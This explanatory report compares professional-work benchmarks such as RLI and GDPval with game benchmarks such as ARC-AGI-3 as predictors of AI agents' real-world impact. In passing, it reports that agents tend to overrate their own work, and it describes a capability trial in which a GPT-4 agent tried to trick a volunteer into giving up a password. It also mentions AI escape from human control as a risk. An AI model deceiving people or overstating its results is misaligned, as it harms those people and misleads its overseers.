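# Do benchmarks of professional work predict the impact of AI agents better than games do?

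## What is being compared, and what would it mean to predict impact?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal instead of answering a single question. Researchers test agents on two broad kinds of task. Work-task benchmarks are drawn from paid work, such as fixing a bug in a program, preparing an office document or finishing a freelance project. Game environments, such as video games and puzzles, are artificial worlds with their own rules and goals. Companies choose products partly by these scores, and governments consult them when writing policy, so it matters whether a good score in either setting reliably predicts what agents will do outside the test.

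### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness (some authors write "scaffold"), turns that text into action. At each step the harness assembles the model's input from the task, some instructions, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model outputs, for example, a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness feeds back to it. This point is central to the argument of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

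A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The scorer may be a program, a second language model or a human expert. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the record of what an agent wrote from the outcome. For example, an agent may end its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

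Every agent score measures a model and a harness together. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of one another, so changing the harness mattered about twice as much as the choice among those models. The effect is sometimes smaller. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, and each model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points. But the amount of text the model had to process per solved task differed by up to 40 times. That amount largely determines the bill, which a buyer would care about and the pass rate doesn't measure.

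Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the top scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index that runs from 0 to 1. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison, the formula replaces the number of tasks with its square root. On a 400-task benchmark, which therefore counts as 20 tasks, scores of 92% and 90% give an R of about 0.22 and an index of about 0.95, so the gap is well within the noise. Scores of 90% and 70% give an index of about 0.07. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

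The index can be high even when models have not mastered the task. The leading models may all be stuck at the same low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, or the test may be too small to detect real differences between them. They also found that benchmarks with secret test items were no less saturated than public ones, but this finding is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were secret.

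Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce answers it has in effect already seen. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that contaminated scores overstate what a model can do, and that progress on the benchmark becomes a worse guide to progress in the underlying skill. This can happen even when developers act in good faith. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, points out that such developers still train on text from the web, and that a popular benchmark gradually selects for techniques that happen to suit it.

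### The 2023 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, faced a practical choice between work and games in November 2023, when it announced funding for new benchmarks of LLM agents (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). At the time, some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors before the technology ran into fundamental limits.

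Open Philanthropy judged that existing benchmarks could not settle the question. Most consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot and did not test whether it could pursue an open-ended goal. Of the few that tested agents, some used text adventures or video games, whose connection to the real world Open Philanthropy called "unclear and debatable". Most of the rest used realistic tasks, such as finding a simple fact on a website, but these were so small that even a perfect score would not have shown how close agents were to doing a professional's job. People could therefore see the same results and keep their original opinions. Open Philanthropy noted that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the most and least worried participants gave nearly the same forecasts of benchmark scores.

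The funder wanted tests on which a high score would make a skeptic more open to the possibility of large impact soon, and a low score would calm someone who feared imminent catastrophe. It set three criteria for such tests.

The funder put construct validity first, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Here, that was the impact agents would have on the real world in the near future, so the funder preferred tasks that come up in an actual profession, in settings as close to the professional's own as cost and safety allowed.

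It also asked for consequential tasks. The hardest should take a typical expert in a fairly common and lucrative occupation at least a few hours, so that a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do them would matter a great deal.

The remaining criterion was a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, and a test whose scores rise that suddenly gives poor warning. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to guarantee smooth progress, but it suggested partial credit. In one earlier trial, an agent built on GPT-4 had tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the target and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it built was unconvincing. A pass-or-fail mark would have lost most of this information about which steps the agent could do.

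The funder allowed games, but on stricter terms. It saw "no obvious mapping" between a level of play in a game like chess and a level of real-world impact, and it expected skeptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions from the same result. Applicants who proposed an artificial environment had to argue convincingly that it still had high construct validity. In the slides for its webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the funder ruled out most "toy settings" but acknowledged "a fine line between simulation and game" and invited applicants to make their case.

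Open Philanthropy was willing to trade away low cost, objective marking, exact repeatability and a large number of tasks for realism, though benchmark designers usually prize all four. One of its example tasks, which a script could not mark, was to provide a meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours to prepare it. The agent would have to order ingredients online, hire a human cook and direct the cook's work.

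Individual grants went up to about $3 million. Open Philanthropy recommended, for example, $2,937,000 for a cybersecurity benchmark at Stanford University and $517,693 for a data-science benchmark led by researchers at Cambridge. It closed the request in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. The request excluded randomised trials and other direct studies of how LLMs affect work, which fell under its companion, the *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*. That request closed after $2 million in grants, so far more money went into building tests than into measuring the outcomes needed to check them.

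### Two kinds of validity

That imbalance matters because a test can be valid in more than one sense. One is construct validity, which Open Philanthropy illustrated with a survey that measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. An unhappy person may say they are satisfied because the truth is awkward, in which case the survey measures both well-being and politeness.

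Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast a later outcome measured outside the test. A driving school could check the predictive validity of its practice test by comparing pupils' marks with their accident records two years later. The school would need the accident records for this, but not a theory of good driving.

Psychologists often treat predictive validity as part of construct validity, as do Bean and colleagues, but it is better to separate the two when comparing work tasks with games. A task copied from an accountant's work may look valid, yet its scores may predict little about accounting firms if the copy leaves out what makes the job hard. A puzzle that resembles no job might predict fairly well if it draws on a general ability that many jobs need. We can't tell whether either is true by inspecting the tasks, but benchmark designers seldom do much more. Of the benchmark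 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether benchmarks of economic tasks measure something distinct from general skill at tests, and its two analyses gave different answers. The pattern of correlations suggested that they do not, because the economic benchmarks formed no cluster of their own. But when Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted the missing economic scores, a model with several underlying abilities did better than one with a single general ability. This held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Because Zhu predicted only benchmark scores, the study leaves open whether any of these tests predicts field outcomes, meaning results measured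 in real use.

### Rank, level and timing

"Predicting impact" can mean at least three things. A benchmark might predict which of several models will be more useful (rank), how much of some real activity a model can do (level), or when a given amount of impact will arrive (timing). A benchmark that predicts rank may not predict level or timing. Suppose, for example, that an accounting firm tries three models, released six months apart, and records how many of its jobs each one completes without rework by staff.

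| Model | Released | Benchmark score | Jobs completed without rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2030 | 30% | 2% |
| B | July 2030 | 50% | 5% |
| C | January 2031 | 70% | 9% |

The benchmark ranks the models perfectly, so a firm that only wants to know which one to buy could rely on it without running a trial. But it is a poor measure of how much real work a model can do, since a model that scores 70% succeeds at only 9% of the real jobs. The firm could learn to convert benchmark scores into real success rates, but only after collecting field data, and the conversion might not hold for the next model or for another law firm.

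The benchmark is no better at predicting timing. Someone who took the score at face value would have concluded in July 2030 that agents could do half the firm's work. If the actual share keeps rising by four percentage points every six months, it will reach half in early 2036. Even a benchmark that got the level right could miss the timing, because the date also depends on prices, regulation and how fast firms reorganise.

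A benchmark that counts only finished projects can also understate an agent's effect. An agent that completes only 3% of projects alone might still save every employee an hour a day.

Most leaderboards are built to rank AI systems, and Zhu notes that these rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Forecasting unemployment or catastrophe requires estimating the size and timing of the impact. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on combining many benchmarks into one scale, concedes several obstacles to such forecasts: benchmarks often lack realism, fall far short of covering all economically useful tasks and use set-ups unlike those of commercial products.

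### Economic impact and dangerous impact

Economic impact also needs to be divided into separate outcomes: the share of tasks that agents take over, workers' hourly output, the revenue of firms that sell or use agents, and employment. These can change independently. A company may earn a great deal from selling agents while its customers gain little, and workers may become more productive without anyone losing a job.

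Risk-relevant impact means harm, or capabilities that make harm more likely. Open Philanthropy asked for tests of whether agents could steal or destroy billions of dollars in value, help develop biological weapons, or greatly speed up research, especially on AI. Faster research is also an economic impact, but it counts as a risk because AI systems that improve AI could outpace society's ability to respond.

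A single agent can look weak by the economic standard and alarming by the other. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and over a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The first figure matters to an employer who lets the agent handle refunds, and the second matters to an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught.

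Coefficient Giving's view of games shifted somewhat once it focused on risk. In its 2025 follow-up request, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, it still preferred tasks that mirror professional work, and it preferred direct tests of dangerous skills to tests of general precursors. But it also wanted to measure how quickly agents master unfamiliar, hostile environments, since an AI system that escaped human control would need that ability, and it named "novel games" as one possible way to test this.

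### From the board game to the live job

Benchmarks range from games to work, and many fall somewhere in between. Board games are at the artificial end, with fixed rules, a clear winner and no customer. Chess is the usual example. The game environments in AgentBench, a suite that also includes coding and web tasks, are roughly at this end too.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of new puzzle environments built solely to test agents. An agent's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a first-time human player. The puzzles are no closer to a job in content than chess is, but they resemble work in one way that chess does not, in that newcomers are not given the rules.

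The tasks in a simulated business begin to resemble paid work. In τ2-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The simulation can still be narrower than the real job. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but the benchmark marked the attempt as a failure because its designers had not foreseen that solution.

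Professional tasks that someone has prepared for testing are further up. SWE-bench Verified uses real faults that people reported in popular open-source programs. The agent passes if its repair makes the failing tests succeed and breaks nothing else. GDPval, in which expert graders compare a model's office work with a professional's, is on the same step. The material is real, but somebody has already chosen the problem, gathered the files and decided what counts as finished, which are a large part of the work in many jobs.

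The live job is at the top, with real money and people who can complain. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test of this sort, in which an AI system is told to make a million dollars. Open Philanthropy cited this as an extremely consequential task. Success would need little interpretation, but failure would be harder to interpret because a sound business can fail through bad luck and no two attempts would face the same market conditions.

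Realism also differs from difficulty. WebShop, a benchmark in which agents buy products on a mock shopping site, resembles daily life far more than chess does, but it is much easier than most paid work. Research has concentrated on the lower and middle steps. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% included at least some tasks made for the benchmark. Their review includes conference papers only through 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses much of the recent effort to test agents on professional work.

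## How does a benchmark of professional work arrive at its score?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is one of the more realistic of these recent benchmarks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. An agent gets a brief and input files for each project, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

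### One project, from brief to verdict

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed RLI with the data company Scale AI. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a project involving an engagement ring. The ring has an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone, and the client wants to see it with a marquise cut (a pointed oval). The deliverables are an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. The input is an image file with a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

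The professional who did the job supplies the brief, the input files and the finished work, and usually reports the hours and the price. The researchers arrange the brief under standard headings and replace real company names and logos with invented ones.

The agent receives the brief, the files and a list of file formats that the evaluators' viewing software can open. When the benchmark launched, agents were instructed not to ask questions. In the current set-up, the agent works on a virtual Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and it can type commands or operate the programs by mouse and keyboard. A second agent, the critic, opens the files the first agent produces and checks them against the brief. The first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

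Three people then evaluate the result independently. Each reads the brief, studies the professional's version and opens the agent's files. The evaluator can decide that a client would reject the agent's work, that it is as good as the professional's, or that it is better. The last two verdicts count as a pass, and the majority decides. Evaluators don't use a detailed checklist, because in early trials some deliverables met every item on one and still fell short of professional standards. They make allowances for flaws in the human version, so if the professional left out a minor component, the agent can leave it out too.

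Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, made a much better ring than earlier agents had. But the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the Center concluded that a client would not accept the work. Scale AI's launch announcement, *The Remote Labor Index*, describes a far worse attempt at what seems to be the same job. The agent in that attempt ignored the client's picture and submitted two newly generated images of rings that didn't match each other. Neither attempt adds to the automation rate.

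RLI therefore has a second score that measures partial progress, as Open Philanthropy had wanted. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables and choose the one closer to being acceptable. Their choices determine each agent's rating under Elo, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The human professionals are rated 1,000, and the best agent at launch was rated 509.

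Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each pass-or-fail verdict and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, because nearly everything fails. The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, re-evaluated deliverables from 50 random projects, and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. A sample of 50 still can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the automation rate of 2.5%.

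### What the 240 projects contain

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way, rejected many, and added a few dozen from other sources. The final projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The mean price was $632.60 and the median was $200. A few very large jobs, of up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the means. The professionals reported these figures themselves, though their hours and prices correlate well.

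Together the projects were worth $143,991. Manus, the commercial agent that scored highest when the benchmark launched, passed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Agents did best on jobs such as separating vocals from a backing track, making logos and writing reports. They often failed for basic reasons. Some submitted corrupted files, and a typical failure at the time was submitting an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one.

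The score depends on the work the researchers left out as well as the projects they included. They excluded physical work, teamwork, jobs that depend on talking to the client, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded anything their viewing software couldn't display. Only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories remain, and the projects lean heavily towards video, 3D modelling, design and audio.

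They dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Including them would have raised the starting score above 2.5%. Leaving out conversations with clients probably raises the score, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Experts, rubrics and scripts

To build OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each produce over 5% of US GDP. From each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, for a total of 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client.

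The paper's text gives an average of 7 hours of expert work per task, while its summary statistics for the full set give a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of 4. The mean task value is $391 and the median is $147. These dollar values are estimated from typical wages, whereas most RLI prices are what a client paid.

Experts in the task's occupation grade it by ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of which was made by a human. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work at least as good as the human's. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%, on a public subset of 220 tasks. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

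Work that loses on GDPval can still be usable, so a loss there differs from a failure on RLI. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. The win-or-tie rate counts all of these losses equally.

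Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how a model's win rate affects the time a task takes a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the professional would need alone, and w the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, w was 39% and M about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is about 360 minutes. The professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model, although the model by itself is 90 times as fast. On these averages, a model with a win rate below about 28% would slow the professional down. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which in some jobs could matter more than the time saved or lost.

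*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) adds clutter by making agents search through the files from a simulated project. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each, with one expert playing the client. They sent emails, did research and drafted documents, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that require material from those files. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio using the share price from one file and the earnings from another.

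The experts estimated that the tasks take 1.82 hours on average. When other experts did 96 of them from scratch, they took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an estimated 1.70 for those tasks. Each task has a rubric of up to ten true-or-false statements, usually about four. A language model checks each statement, and the agent passes only if all are true. The best agent at launch, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. When agents attempted each task eight times, GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but no agent solved more than 13.4% all eight times. The task writers tried their drafts on leading agents and revised them to be harder, so the pass rate is probably lower than it would be on a random sample of such work.

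Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses almost no human graders. Scripts check most of the results, for example by measuring how far a machined surface deviates from the reference. The 1,490 task instances cover 55 fields and come from over 250 experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. On the hardest tier, no agent passed more than 2.6%.

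*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is older and more artificial. It simulates a software firm with its own internal websites and gives the agent 175 tasks in areas such as coding, project management and finance. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, and the agent sometimes has to message them for missing information. Half of each task's score is the fraction of checkpoint points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it finishes the task. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 30.3% of the tasks and averaged 39.3% on the combined score. It must therefore have earned about 48% of the checkpoint points on average, many of them on tasks it didn't finish.

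*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents for the research organisation Epoch AI, and is the source of the GDPval and APEX-Agents scores in the table. Those scores date from February 2026, so newer models probably do better.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Human time | Grader | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Completed projects, mostly from freelancers | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 | Three human evaluators | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5); 41.3% reported second-hand for Fable 5.2 |
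| GDPval | Tasks that experts based on their own work | Mean about 7 hours | Experts in the same occupation, blind | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks that experts wrote inside staged projects | Mean estimate 1.8 hours | Language model with a rubric | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts | 24.0% (GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026) |
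| TheAgentCompany | Tasks written for a simulated firm | – | Scripts, with a language model for some checkpoints | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |

Each benchmark defines success differently, so the last column doesn't show how much professional work AI can do. RLI and Agents' Last Exam are both presented as measures of economically valuable work, but they rank Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in opposite order. On RLI, Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 24.0%, slightly ahead of Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code at 22.0%.

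### What testing removes from the work

A benchmark has to give every agent the same task and score the result in a reasonable time, which rules out much of ordinary work. Brand and Burnham point out that in RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the agent reads one fixed prompt, works alone and hands in its files. Real clients often discover what they want by seeing a first draft, and then change the brief. TheAgentCompany lets the agent talk to simulated colleagues, but the goal of the task stays fixed.

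The tasks also lack company context. An employee has to know the firm's policies, strategy and usual practices, and none of the three benchmarks in the review tests this. Removing confidential and personal data may simplify the material further. The lack of company context probably affects RLI the least, since freelancers normally start a project knowing little about the client's business.

RLI and GDPval also leave out irrelevant files, so the agent doesn't have to search for what it needs. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to search through duplicates and unrelated projects, though Brand and Burnham could not say how closely this resembles the mess on a real company's computers.

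An OpenAI experiment gives an idea of how much this tidying helps. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out hints such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A professional might have struggled with the shorter prompts too, but in a real office they could have asked someone for that context.

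The grading also includes no follow-up on how the work is used. An RLI evaluator can approve a floor plan in minutes, but a client would learn more when a builder tried to use it. In benchmarks that allow web access, an agent may also be able to look up what happened after the date at which a task is set. About 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a date that has since passed, including one that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

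Most of these simplifications make the test easier than the job, but some test conditions make it harder. For example, RLI's Linux desktop can't run Photoshop, so agents have to use less capable substitutes.

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise, mostly as an assistant for isolated tasks. They think even near-perfect scores would not mean that agents could take over whole professions. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results. This is plausible given what the tests leave out, but the review includes no field outcomes to support it.

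### How much of the rise comes from better models?

The best RLI score rose from 2.5% at launch (6 of 240 projects) to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6 (10 projects) and then to 15.8% with Fable 5 (38 projects). The first increase, of four projects, could be luck, but the second is much too large for that. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

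The test conditions changed a lot over the same period. At launch, the computer-use harness had a default limit of one hour, and agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, with a cap of $30 according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Agents now have up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they need one, and the critic described above. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results, but it hasn't published a figure or run an old model under the new conditions, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gain came from the changes in the test.

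Some comparisons help separate the effect of better models from that of better testing conditions. RLI's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5. It still scored only 3.75%, so those changes evidently weren't enough for that model. Later, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code under the new conditions and scored 8.3% and 15.8%. The 7.5-point gap between them is more than half of the total rise since launch, and most of it probably reflects the difference between the models. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center set both budgets so that few projects would reach the limit. The other 5.8 points of the rise came from some mixture of better models and better conditions.

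On Agents' Last Exam, the model also mattered more than the harness, by a factor of about three across all of Sun and colleagues' tests. When they ran GPT-5.5 in five harnesses, they got pass rates between 19.1% and 24.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that the harness mattered more on SWE-bench Pro, so the effect of a harness depends on which models and tasks are compared.

The top score on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 74% in a few months. OpenAI found that a prompt telling GPT-5 to inspect its own documents for errors raised its win rate by 5 points, which suggests that better instructions could explain a modest part of the increase. The rise on APEX-Agents, from 24.0% to 30%, is harder to attribute to particular causes because there is no comparable experiment. Brand and Burnham suspect that the benchmark's harness holds models back by making them learn unfamiliar tools for tasks they could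 do directly in code.

Changes to a product can also lower a score. Mercor, which created APEX-Agents, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter that passes some requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on Mercor's software benchmark fell by about 10 points, while its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

A much larger rise on RLI may have followed. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. These percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51 and 50), so they probably come from complete runs. But they are a developer's figures, reported second-hand, and the Scale Labs leaderboard listed none of the three models after the Fable 5 evaluation. Until the evaluators' verdicts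 and the budgets are public, 15.8% is the safer figure. If 41.3% holds up, the best agent's automation rate will have grown more than sixteenfold in about a year.

### The automated judge that failed

Human grading is slow and expensive. Evaluating one agent on RLI takes about 137 hours, with three verdicts per project at 11.4 minutes each. GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, because OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks and each comparison took over an hour.

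The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables in real software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center calibrated this judge by adjusting a single threshold until its pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two models it had not used for calibration. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

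The judge still ranked the models well. Its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An automated judge like this could help a developer see whether a new model is better than the last one. But it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how much freelance work AI can do. Calibrating it on old models doesn't solve this, because the errors grew as the work improved.

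An AI judge can miss flaws in the work it grades. One architecture project asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around. Today's agents still operate such software poorly, so an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the agents it is grading.

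Other benchmarks have had more success with cheaper, automated grading, but on narrower questions. The language model that grades APEX-Agents agreed with human experts on 98.5% of individual rubric statements, most of which concern specific facts or numbers. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval judges overall quality. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

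Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing tasks that a script can check. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", because a script can't measure how good the game is. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the two versions move by move. The second task is much easier to grade, but it doesn't require the agent to design anything.

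## How does a game benchmark arrive at its score?

Games are easier to grade than freelance projects because the program that runs a game also detects when a player has won. Benchmark designers still have to decide how much credit to give a slow or clumsy win. ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores to agents that use fewer actions. Its best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, but the model that reached 99.9% scored only 62.7% in a harness that kept less of its reasoning.

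### What the player sees

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, made 135 games for the benchmark and describes their format in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. The picture changes only when the agent acts, so fast reactions don't help.

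The agent is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It must find out what the keys do, what it controls and what counts as winning. One maze-like game, for example, has guards and moving patrols, and a new player has to watch each shape to learn what it does.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a player should need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. They also tried to keep the games different, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

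ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its own competition. It is careful about what it publishes because it believes that its earlier puzzles ended up in training data. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of those earlier puzzles, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

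Before accepting a game, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try it at a test centre in San Francisco. It kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. In total, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

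### How actions become a percentage

For each level that the agent completes, the score is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the agent took. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives examples with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

The last example can't occur on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. That agent scores 0% for the level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

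The baseline is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. The limit on a level score was 100% at launch and is now 115%, so an agent can make up for a weak level by using fewer actions than the baseline on others. The paper's formula squares the 1.15, which would give 132%, but its text and the scoring documentation both put the limit at 115%.

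Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15, or about 11%. With perfect play on those three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all the games.

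The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for as long as it likes before each move without losing points, but exploratory moves carry a quadratic penalty, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. This rule favours agents that reason at length and make few exploratory moves, which suits jobs where mistakes are expensive and computing is cheap. In much office work, however, a few extra clicks do little harm, and an employer would care more about the computing bill.

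### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed the scoring rules in April, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised list with 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. All of these scores are on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models.

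The benchmark is saturated in the second harness. ARC Prize described Astra's result as meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It noted that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It had not named a successor to the benchmark but was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

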